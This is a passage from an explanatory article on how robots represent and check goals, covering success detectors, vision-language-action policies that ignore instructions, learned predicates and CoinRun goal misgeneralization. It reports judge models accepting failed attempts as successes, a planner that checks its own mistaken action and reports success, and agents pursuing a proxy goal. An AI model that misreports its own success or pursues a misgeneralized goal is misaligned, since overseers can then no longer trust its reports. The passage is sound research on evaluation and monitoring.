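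The direct evidence on false positives comes from a set of 30 failed kitchen attempts. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of the failures in the main test and 17 in a separate run, so it accepted 18 and 13 failed attempts as successes. Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model that did almost as well overall, detected 22 in the main test and 19 in the separate run. Of two specialised detectors, RoboReward-8B detected none and RoboFAC-7B detected all 30, but only because RoboFAC-7B labels almost everything a failure. On a different set, it rejected 28 of 30 successful attempts. Thirty attempts are too few for precise rates, and these failures were scripted, but the results show that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. RoboFAC's published accuracy of 80.6 per cent came from data in which 79.7 per cent of the attempts were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored almost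 as well.

Models judged attempts well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its hole, none scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's written reasoning. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. In another, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two others show them still on the table. Gemma classified both attempts as successes. These are selected examples, but they fit a general tendency to accept an attempt when the evidence is unclear. Gemma's reasoning was longer for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

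One helpful remedy was cropping the images to the part that decides the outcome. This raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. However, Gemini detected only 15 of the 30 kitchen failures with cropping, compared with 17 without it.

Training a model specifically to judge whether a robot has succeeded works well on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2 per cent balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by the type of robot used in training. For 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots, it reports a different measure, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. This was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the same model before the special training. All five specialised detectors in FailBench also scored below the models they were based on, though two of the differences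 were tiny. An engineer should therefore test a judge on the robot and task it will assess.

### When the planner marks its own work

In the kitchen version of Inner Monologue, a language model planned the robot's actions and a separate image model checked whether they had succeeded. ER 2 can do both, so it can use the plan and the earlier steps when it checks the result. But the same mistake can then affect both the action and the check. If ER 2 mistakes box 1 for box 2, it may direct the robot to push box 1 to the door, check the same box afterwards, and report success.

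A version of this problem already existed in Inner Monologue's simulated tests, because the language model wrote both the plan and the list of relations to check. If asked to put blocks in bowls of a different colour, the model could mistakenly list matching colours and then get a correct report that every relation on the list held. The mistake would go undetected even though the simulator had perfect information about the blocks.

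It isn't clear how often planners and judges share errors in practice. FailBench covers only failures of execution, so it doesn't test whether a judge would notice that the plan was wrong from the start. It also tested Gemini 3 Flash, not ER 2, which is based on the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. It does measure how much different judges' errors overlap, by dividing the number of attempts that two models both get wrong by the number that at least one gets wrong. The average over all pairs was 0.28. For the three sizes of Qwen3-VL, it was 0.36 to 0.46, which suggests that related models share more errors. However, two weak models from different families had an overlap of 0.68. Both had missed most of the 30 kitchen failures, so a shared tendency to answer "success" can also produce high overlap.

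Using a different model as the judge should therefore help somewhat, but it isn't a complete solution. A majority vote among the three best models in FailBench scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly tasks, the vote scored only 0.55.

A different kind of sensor might help more. Four of FailBench's sources include recordings of force or sound, but the models received only images and the instruction. A robot with a touch sensor like Shakey's push bar wouldn't have to infer from a picture whether it was touching a box, though the sensor couldn't identify which box it was.

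## Robot policies trained end to end on instructions

A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that turns an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" directly into movement. Unlike SayCan, it doesn't choose from a list of separate skills. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example. Such a network is a policy, meaning that it maps observations to actions, and engineers call it "end to end" because they train the whole path from camera to motors.

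### From a sentence to a movement

π0.5, the motor model in the Pigey experiments, came from the company Physical Intelligence in 2025. Its trained network is public, so other researchers can run it and alter its parts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, explain how it controls a simulated arm:

1. The network receives an image from a fixed camera, an image from a camera on the wrist, and the instruction. It divides these into image patches and short pieces of text, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token.
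2. The largest part of the network, which first learned from pictures and text, processes the tokens together. Through a mechanism called attention, each token can take in information from others, so the token for an image patch can take in the word "bowl".
3. A smaller part, the action expert, starts with random numbers in place of the next ten actions. It reads the image and instruction tokens and adjusts the numbers in small steps.
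4. The arm carries out the first five actions, the cameras take new images, and the process starts again.

Each adjustment in the third step follows this rule:

`new numbers = old numbers + step size × v`

Here *v* is the network's prediction of how the numbers should change. In a made-up example, one number represents sideways movement, and it starts at a random value of 0.9 when the right value is −0.1. A perfect prediction would be *v* = −1, and ten steps of size 0.1 would bring the number to −0.1. The random start does not depend on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through *v*.

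For training, developers mostly use recordings of people operating robots, each with a written instruction. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, which describes a later model from the same company, give the aim of such training, here slightly simplified:

`maximise the average of log P(recorded actions | recent observations, instruction)`

This formula rewards the network for predicting what the person did next, not for reaching the goal or obeying the instruction. Words gain influence over the motors only if they improve that prediction. Suppose every recording from the clock room shows box 2 being pushed to the door. A picture of the room is then enough to predict the movements, so the network can learn to predict them without using the words. If half the recordings show box 1 instead, the same picture precedes two different movements, and only the words distinguish them.

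### Where the goal is

A robot with a policy trained end to end on instructions has no goal formula. The policy takes the instruction as an input alongside the images, and usually has no output that means "done". LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, has a goal test for each task, but the test is in the simulator. An attempt succeeds if the test is met at any moment before a time limit. On a real robot, a person, a timer or a separate success detector has to end the attempt.

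Like π0.5, Herbert, Brooks's can-collecting robot, had no test for its goal as a whole. In both cases, the goal depends on choices people made beforehand, when they wired Herbert's behaviors or selected the recordings used to train π0.5. Giving Herbert a new job meant building new parts, but a person can give π0.5 a new job by typing a sentence, if training has linked those words to suitable movements.

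Herbert and π0.5 also differ greatly inside. Herbert's hand closed when something interrupted a beam, and anybody could find that rule in its program. π0.5 has billions of learned parameters, and its internal states vary with which object the instruction names and where that object is. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which of this information affects the arm.

Some newer models receive more explicit goals. π0.7 can take a written subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. A second model generates the pictures, and Ai and colleagues use them to guide the arm. Comparing them with the current camera images to test whether the goal has been reached would be a further step. The program that writes the subtasks may also move on to the next one without testing whether the last one is finished.

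### Changing the words, the places and the target

Many policies complete over 90 per cent of the tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, but the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in the objects' positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore changed one thing at a time. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) averages the first *LIBERO-PRO* results for π0.5, a policy that completes about 97 per cent of the original tasks. π0.5 completed 95.8 per cent with reworded instructions, 96.0 per cent with altered objects, 20.8 per cent when objects swapped places, and 0.75 per cent when the task itself changed.

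The two high scores are weak evidence of understanding, because a policy could also achieve them by repeating its training movements regardless of the instruction. Policies seem to do this in some of Zhou and colleagues' examples. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed where it usually stood. Herbert's hand would have stayed open, since nothing would have broken its beam. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still reached for the salad dressing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect memorised movements rather than an understanding of instructions.

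The score of 0.75 per cent is probably too harsh. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that results on changed tasks depend on which instruction the testing program passes to the policy. If it passes the old task's instruction, a robot that obeys will fail. In an independent test they cite, which used the instruction stored with the new task, π0.5 scored 26 per cent. That is still poor, but it is not evidence that instructions have almost no effect.

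Two other groups tested more directly whether policies use language. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded instructions, left them blank, and rearranged objects. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction in one test and, in another, asked for a different but feasible task in a familiar scene. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by π0.5, its predecessor π0, and OpenVLA-OFT, another public model.

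| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| Reworded instruction (Fei and colleagues) | 81.5 | 61.0 | not tested |
| Objects moved or added (Fei and colleagues) | 77.1 | 70.4 | not tested |
| No instruction (Fang and colleagues) | 69.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 |
| Different task, familiar scene (Fang and colleagues) | 0.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |

Fei and colleagues also changed the target object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. They conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. This fits OpenVLA-OFT well but is too strong for π0, which lost a third of its success rate when the instruction was reworded and most of it when there was no instruction.

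Fang and colleagues give a more limited explanation, which they call a vision shortcut, in which the scene suggests a familiar task so strongly that the instruction often can't override it. When they asked π0.5 for a different task, the gripper touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of attempts and the familiar task's object in 65.6 per cent. In one group of tests, removing the familiar task's object from the scene raised the three models' average success from 20 to 40 per cent.

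The results also depend on whether the policy needed the instructions to tell its training tasks apart. In one part of LIBERO, all the tasks share a scene and differ mainly in their instructions. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 10 per cent of these tasks, compared with 98.2 per cent in a part where the scene alone identifies the task. Fei and colleagues, however, found the main drop in the long tasks. On a different benchmark, *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions completed 44.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them.

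The problem also occurs outside simulation. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of taking the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The arm went to the correct cup in only 20 per cent of trials when asked for the left one, and 30 per cent when asked for the right one. There were ten trials per instruction, so these rates are rough.

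### A remembered place against the camera image

Zhang and colleagues found that two policies can make the same mistake for different reasons. They asked for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of six policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the original task's location regardless of the instruction. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 did respond to the instruction, but they went to where the requested object had stood in the training recordings for that object, although it was now somewhere else.

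In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action expert directly or by way of the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, over 200 attempts with objects that had moved:

| Route blocked | Attempts that reached the moved object |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The route through the image therefore helps the arm find the object, while the direct route often sends it to the old place. Blocking the direct route had almost no effect in the original scenes, where the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both routes lead to the same place if nothing has been moved, so training doesn't distinguish between them.

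Shakey also drove to the wrong place when its record of a box's location was wrong, but a new picture could correct the record. The remembered places in π0.5 are part of the trained network, and new camera images don't change them. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by amplifying the image route's effect on *v* and subtracting the direct route's effect. In one group of tasks with moved objects, this raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The method did not help with the barbecue sauce, because the network's attention hardly distinguished the sauce from other objects.

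### New homes and wider training

The strongest evidence that these policies do more than memorise comes from tests in places the robot has never seen. All the tests in *π0.5* (2025) took place in surroundings absent from the training data, including three real homes. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 follows varied instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. They also report that a type of robot for which there was no laundry-folding data folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

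These are the developer's own results, but a policy can't succeed in a new kitchen by remembering where that kitchen's cups are. It could still guess the task from the scene, such as by putting dirty dishes in a sink whatever the instruction was. Giving several different orders in the same new room would be a better test of whether it uses language. The LIBERO results come from policies that developers had trained further on about 50 demonstrations per task in nearly the same layout. They show that narrow training can produce shortcuts, but don't show that every such model must have them.

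More varied training data does help. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional varied demonstrations, which raised its overall LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Singh and Kanjilal generated about 130,000 demonstrations with objects and furniture in random positions. Their policy, RageVLA, scored 72 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53 per cent for the much larger π0.5. On changed tasks it scored 52 per cent, twice the corrected figure for π0.5.

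RageVLA also has a separate program that turns each camera image into a list of objects and their positions. The list resembles Shakey's AT statements, except that the program produces a new one from each image. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in the list but left the images correct, the success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, so the policy does rely on the list. The program learned from labels supplied by the simulator, and such labels would be harder to get in a real kitchen.

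Other 2026 models give mixed results on LIBERO-PRO. The reasoning model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* learned only from LIBERO tasks, while *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) describes a policy that also had its final training on LIBERO:

| Change | π0.5 | HABILIS Brain 0 | Reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8 | 93.0 | 73.3 |
| Altered objects | 96.0 | 71.9 | 60.2 |
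| Objects in swapped places | 20.8 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| Different task | 0.75, or 26 in the later test | 21.5 | 57.4 |

The reasoning model does far better where repeating a memorised movement fails, but worse where repeating it would work. Perhaps rewording lowers its score more because its actions depend more on the words, though we can't tell from these scores alone. Averaging all four rows hides this difference, so two models with similar LIBERO-PRO totals may behave very differently.

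Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen too. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent overall, about two points above π0.5, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 per cent for the model ABot-M0 without extra training on the changed scenes. The best model in Fei and colleagues' original comparison scored 69.6 per cent before they added their own training data. But the language part of LIBERO-Plus only rewords the same task, so a policy can pass it without using the words, and *RoboSeed* warns against treating its result as evidence that the model understands all language variations. The layout changes are also milder than those in LIBERO-PRO. π0.5 completes 85.8 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus layout tasks, compared with 16.6 per cent of the LIBERO-PRO tasks in which the requested object swaps places with another. A successor benchmark, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), also introduces changes while the robot is working.

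### Reading success and failure from inside the network

A policy without a goal test may still have internal states that differ between successful and failed attempts. *SAFE* (2025) examined these states in π0-FAST and found that states from failing attempts at different tasks moved into the same region, which it calls a "failure zone". It trains a small network to detect such states. In simulation, two versions of this detector scored between 70 and 93 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfectly separating failures from successes scores 100.

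*Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses small learned models, called probes, to estimate how far a task has progressed. The probes worked better on vision-language-action models than on models trained only with pictures and text, which suggests that learning to act adds information about progress. On real robots, scores for detecting failure ranged from 0.60 on one task, little better than guessing (0.50), to a very good 0.94 on another.

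Developers can also train a policy to estimate its progress while it outputs actions. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that reports this estimate twice a second. Another program smooths the estimates and uses them to decide whether to continue, start the next subtask or make a new plan. In one example, the estimate passes a threshold after a successful grasp but levels off after a missed one. The training values are based on elapsed time, so the midpoint of a recorded subtask is labeled roughly half done. The paper therefore calls the estimate a proxy for completion, not a calibrated test. A robot that moves as usual while holding the wrong object might still report normal progress.

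These methods give a program information to check while the robot runs, but they don't by themselves make the policy use it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 had information about where the moved object was but still usually reached for the old place. A probe also depends on the network that controls the arm. If that network mistakes butter for soup, its internal states may look much like those of a successful attempt, so the probe may miss the error unless it was trained on failures of that kind.

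## Learned predicates, and goals carried over to new sensors

Other researchers keep a planner and operators much like those of STRIPS but have a program learn the predicates from data, instead of searching a trained network for a goal test. SRI's programmers had to decide that Shakey needed the predicates BLOCKED and PUSHABLE, and then write the code that set them.

### Symbols derived from skills

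Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start with a robot that already has skills, such as opening a door, and work out which symbols it needs to plan with those skills. They define a symbol as a name for a set of states, plus a test for whether the current state is in the set. A state is the full list of numbers describing the robot and its surroundings. Each skill has a precondition, the set of states in which it can run, and an effect set, the states in which it can end.

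Suppose the robot may start in any state in a set *Z*. It can be certain of carrying out a plan if, and only if, all of these conditions hold:

```
Z                     ⊆  precondition of skill 1
states after skill 1  ⊆  precondition of skill 2
states after skill 2  ⊆  precondition of skill 3, and so on
```

The goal counts as a last skill that does nothing and can run only in goal states. No other sets appear in these conditions. A robot that has symbols for its skills' preconditions, and can compute the states that can result from each skill, therefore has all it needs to judge any plan made from those skills.

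Most skills change only a few of the numbers. The program records which numbers each skill changes and, when the skill runs, deletes every symbol that depends only on those numbers. This replaces the hand-written delete list, and it would have kept Shakey's model from listing box 2 as blocking two doors at once. Both facts would depend on the position of box 2, so pushing the box to the second door would delete the first fact.

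Konidaris and colleagues give an example from a simulated playroom. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, and 33 numbers describe the room. Pressing a green button turns on the music, and their program produced an operator for this with five symbols:

| Symbol | Role | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| symbol1 | Precondition | The hand is within 0.05 units of the button in each direction |
| symbol2 | Precondition | The eye is within 0.05 units of the button in each direction |
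| symbol3 | Precondition | The light level is above 0 |
| symbol17 | Added | The music volume is between 0.3 and 1.0 |
| symbol18 | Deleted | The music volume is 0 |

With operators like this one, an ordinary planner took about three milliseconds to find a 13-step plan for making a toy monkey cry out.

A person would probably call symbol17 "the music is on", but other symbols may have no such translation, because they divide states according to what the skills can do. If Shakey derived a symbol from its skill of going through a door, the symbol would separate gaps wide enough for its two-foot platform from narrower ones. Shakey would get no symbol for a doorway that keeps a dog in, because none of its skills depends on that. If a person asked for such a doorway, the planner could not express the goal.

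The skills can also require a symbol that a programmer might overlook. The group's robot, Anathema Device, had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. A switch controlled a light inside the cupboard, and when the light was on, it was too bright for the robot to perceive the bottle. A plan for fetching the bottle from the cupboard therefore needs a symbol for the light being off. The robot learned its symbols from depth images, map locations and joint positions. However, its skills used printed tags to find the handles and the bottle, so engineers had already simplified the perception that the preconditions depended on.

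Learning the sets from experience introduces errors. In the playroom, the skill that moves the hand to the green button leaves it up to 0.05 units to either side. After training on thousands of examples, the learned test for pressing the button accepted sideways distances from −0.0497 to 0.0459. Some of the hand's possible positions fall just outside that range, so a planner that requires certainty rejects a plan that works.

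Konidaris and colleagues therefore replaced the sets with probabilities, and multiplied together the probabilities of being able to run each skill in turn. In a treasure-hunting game, their agent learned 345 rules from 4,000 tries at its skills. In less than a fifth of a second, a planner used these rules to solve a task that takes at least 42 skills. Some rules applied to positions inside solid concrete, but they did no harm because the agent could never get there.

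*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a system that reverses the order by first learning symbols from raw demonstrations, then using them to break tasks into parts and learn the skills.

### Predicates proposed by a vision-language model

A vision-language model can propose predicates with readable names. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, describe a program called pix2pred, for a robot that has named skills such as wiping and dumping. It learns from a few demonstrations filmed from a person's point of view:

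1. The model receives the pictures from a demonstration in order, with the name of the skill used between them. It proposes statements that might matter, for example that no objects are on top of the table.
2. The program discards statements about objects that aren't in the demonstration, and replaces the names in the others with variables.
3. The model labels each statement "true", "false" or "unknown" in each picture. "Unknown" counts as false.
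4. A search adds one predicate at a time, always the one that most improves planning on the demonstrations, and stops when the improvement becomes small.
5. In a new room, the model labels only the selected predicates, and a planner looks for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

The search is essential because the model usually proposed more than 100 predicates, and a version of the program that kept them all failed completely in simulation. The search also chooses between near-synonyms, such as NextTo and Touching, partly by how accurately the model labels them.

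Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, against a vision-language model that saw the same demonstrations and planned directly:

| | Clearing and wiping a table | Making juice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 6 | 10 |
| Correct plans, pix2pred | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Correct plans, direct planning | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The difference was largest for new goals that combined parts of several demonstrations, where pix2pred produced 9 correct plans out of 12 and direct planning produced 3. The sample is small, and the number of correct plans doesn't show how often the robot would complete the task.

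People supplied the predicates for stating goals, such as WipedOffTable. The program invented others, such as IsEraser and JuiceMachineOpen, which help the planner find a way to reach those goals. This avoids the difficulty with the dog because the goal starts out in human terms. People also had to describe every relevant object unambiguously, and all the objects had to be in view, which would rule out an order about a box two doorways away.

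The demonstrations contain only successful actions, so pix2pred gets no examples of a skill failing. Two related systems, VisualPredicator and SkillWrapper, have the agent try its skills and compare successes with failures, much as TRAIL did in its simulated worlds. Athalye and colleagues suggest using pix2pred to make a first set of predicates, then refining them with a system of this kind.

### How errors in single predicates add up

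Every failure of pix2pred on the real robot came from a predicate that the vision-language model mislabelled during the test. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of error by giving such models two jobs on the same simulated tasks. As a planner, the model chose actions from a picture. As a grounder, it only answered questions such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and a symbolic planner chose the actions.

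The grounder's questions covered the preconditions before each action and the expected effects after it. If an answer didn't match the plan, the model labelled all the predicates again and the planner made a new plan. PLANEX made similar checks, but it read a stored record where this system used a new picture. The table shows the average share of tasks completed, using five openly available models:

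| Tasks | Model as planner | Model as grounder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking coloured blocks | 9% | 46% |
| Household tasks | 34% | 5% |

The better models were almost always right about which block was on which. In the household tasks, even the best ones were right less than 90 per cent of the time about whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. One attempt could require up to 120 answers. If each answer has the same chance *a* of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* answers are right is *a*ⁿ:

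| Accuracy of each answer | 12 answers | 120 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 28% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

A model would need to be about 99.91 per cent accurate on each answer to get all 120 right nine times out of ten. The real success rate of 5 per cent is far higher than the top row suggests, probably because many attempts need fewer answers and some wrong answers don't affect the plan.

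The model's errors are correlated, however, which can make them harder to correct. In one example, the model judged an open window to be closed, so the planner tried to open it and the simulator rejected the action. The picture had not changed, so asking the model again could easily produce the same mistake. Errors can also block useful actions. In another case, the model denied that an orange block was on top of its column, and the planner then found no way to reach the goal. Merler and colleagues tried reminding the model of the failed action and its earlier answers, but this made little difference.

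The 34 per cent for direct planning in the household tasks is not good evidence that the models could see what was happening. When Merler and colleagues gave one model blank images, its success rate in these tasks stayed at 24 per cent, while its rate with blocks fell from 16 to 4 per cent. The model could apparently guess sensible household actions from the written goal and the other text it received. An earlier comparison had found a large advantage for symbolic planning in household tasks, but only its symbolic version could replan after a failure. GPT-5.2, the newest model in ViPlan, showed the same pattern as the open models.

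### The same formula with a new test

If a symbol names a set of states, its meaning for the robot depends on the test that picks out those states. When engineers replace the robot's camera or a classifier, the wording of a goal that contains BLOCKED stays the same, but the new test now determines the predicate's extension, the set of cases in which it is true.

In the playroom, the hand-written precondition for pressing the green button requires a light level above 0, while the learned one requires a level above about 0.44. The two agree when the light is off or bright, but at a dim 0.3 the hand-written precondition would hold and the learned one would fail, as if the light were off.

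The effect on a goal can be much worse. In a made-up case, Shakey's engineers replace a test that measures the position of box 2 with an image classifier. The old test is true if the box is within a foot of the middle of the doorway. They take 200 camera pictures from across the room, half with the box in the doorway and half with it against a wall, and label them with the old test. The new classifier agrees with all 200 labels, but it has learned to detect whether something blocks the camera's view of the doorway floor.

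| Scene | Old test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box in the doorway, seen from across the room | True | True |
| Box against the wall | False | False |
| Person standing in the doorway | False | True |
| Box in the middle of the room, with the robot behind it, ready to push | False | True |

In the last scene, a tall box hides the doorway from the robot's camera. A teleo-reactive program would therefore stop as soon as the robot was in position, before it had pushed the box, even though the same formula and rules had worked with the old test.

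If the tests agree on 200 pictures, that is good evidence that they agree on similar pictures. If they disagreed on 1.5 per cent of such pictures, the chance of 200 agreements would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The agreement is no evidence about the view from behind the box, because none of the pictures shows it. Harnad called learned features provisional for this reason, and Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition of information likewise depends on which situations the designer counts as possible.

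Running both tests during a few real pushes would expose the disagreement but not show which test is right. A person standing in the doorway stops anyone else from getting through, so the new test may be closer to what someone meant by "blocked".

### Translating a goal between models

An agent might also replace the whole model in which its goal was stated. The old goal may have no definite meaning in the new model, in which case the agent can't plan for it until the goal is redefined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of its environment. De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for redefining their goals, and tries some possible approaches on concrete examples.

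A simple procedure would match the states of the two models and give each new state the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

```
value of new state = sum over old states of
                     P(old state | new state) × value of old state
```

Suppose the old model records a door only as blocked (value 1) or unblocked (value 0), while the new model records the width of the widest gap beside the box. In the old model, Shakey can't go through a blocked door, so it seems natural to match gaps of less than two feet with "blocked". A one-foot gap then has value 1. If the measurements are so poor that a gap is equally likely to be just under or just over two feet, its value is 0.5.

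Suppose the engineers give Shakey a narrower body, one foot wide, which fits through a gap of a foot and a half. In the old model, a blocked door always had a box in front of it and always stopped the robot. In the new model, the robot can get past a box in front of the door. The door still counts as blocked if the procedure matches states by where the box is, but not if it matches them by what the robot can do. The formula gives a result either way, but its probabilities depend on which match the designer chose. The right choice depends on why somebody wanted the door blocked, which the old model doesn't record.

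### CoinRun and goals that generalize wrongly

A policy that learns from rewards can make a similar mistake without having any predicates. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past obstacles to the end of the level and missed the coin.

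"Get the coin" and "reach the end" had agreed on every training level, like the two tests for BLOCKED. Here, though, the game's own test stayed correct and still rewarded only the coin. The error was in the policy, so a perfect success detector would have detected the failures but would not by itself have changed where the agent went.

The mistake became less common when the researchers placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could also find coins elsewhere. Even with this fairly small change, the coin is not always at the wall, so running to the end no longer works every time.

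*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent named ACE that kept learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards, and reports that it pursued the right goal. This shows that more rewards aren't always necessary, but the test is easier than one in which the agent must handle the changed levels without further learning.

These were small agents in a simple game, but robot policies have since shown much the same fault. π0.5 often reached for where an object had been in its training recordings. More varied demonstrations helped other robot policies too. The equivalent remedy for the door classifier would be to add training pictures taken from behind the box, but the engineers would first have to realise that this view was missing.
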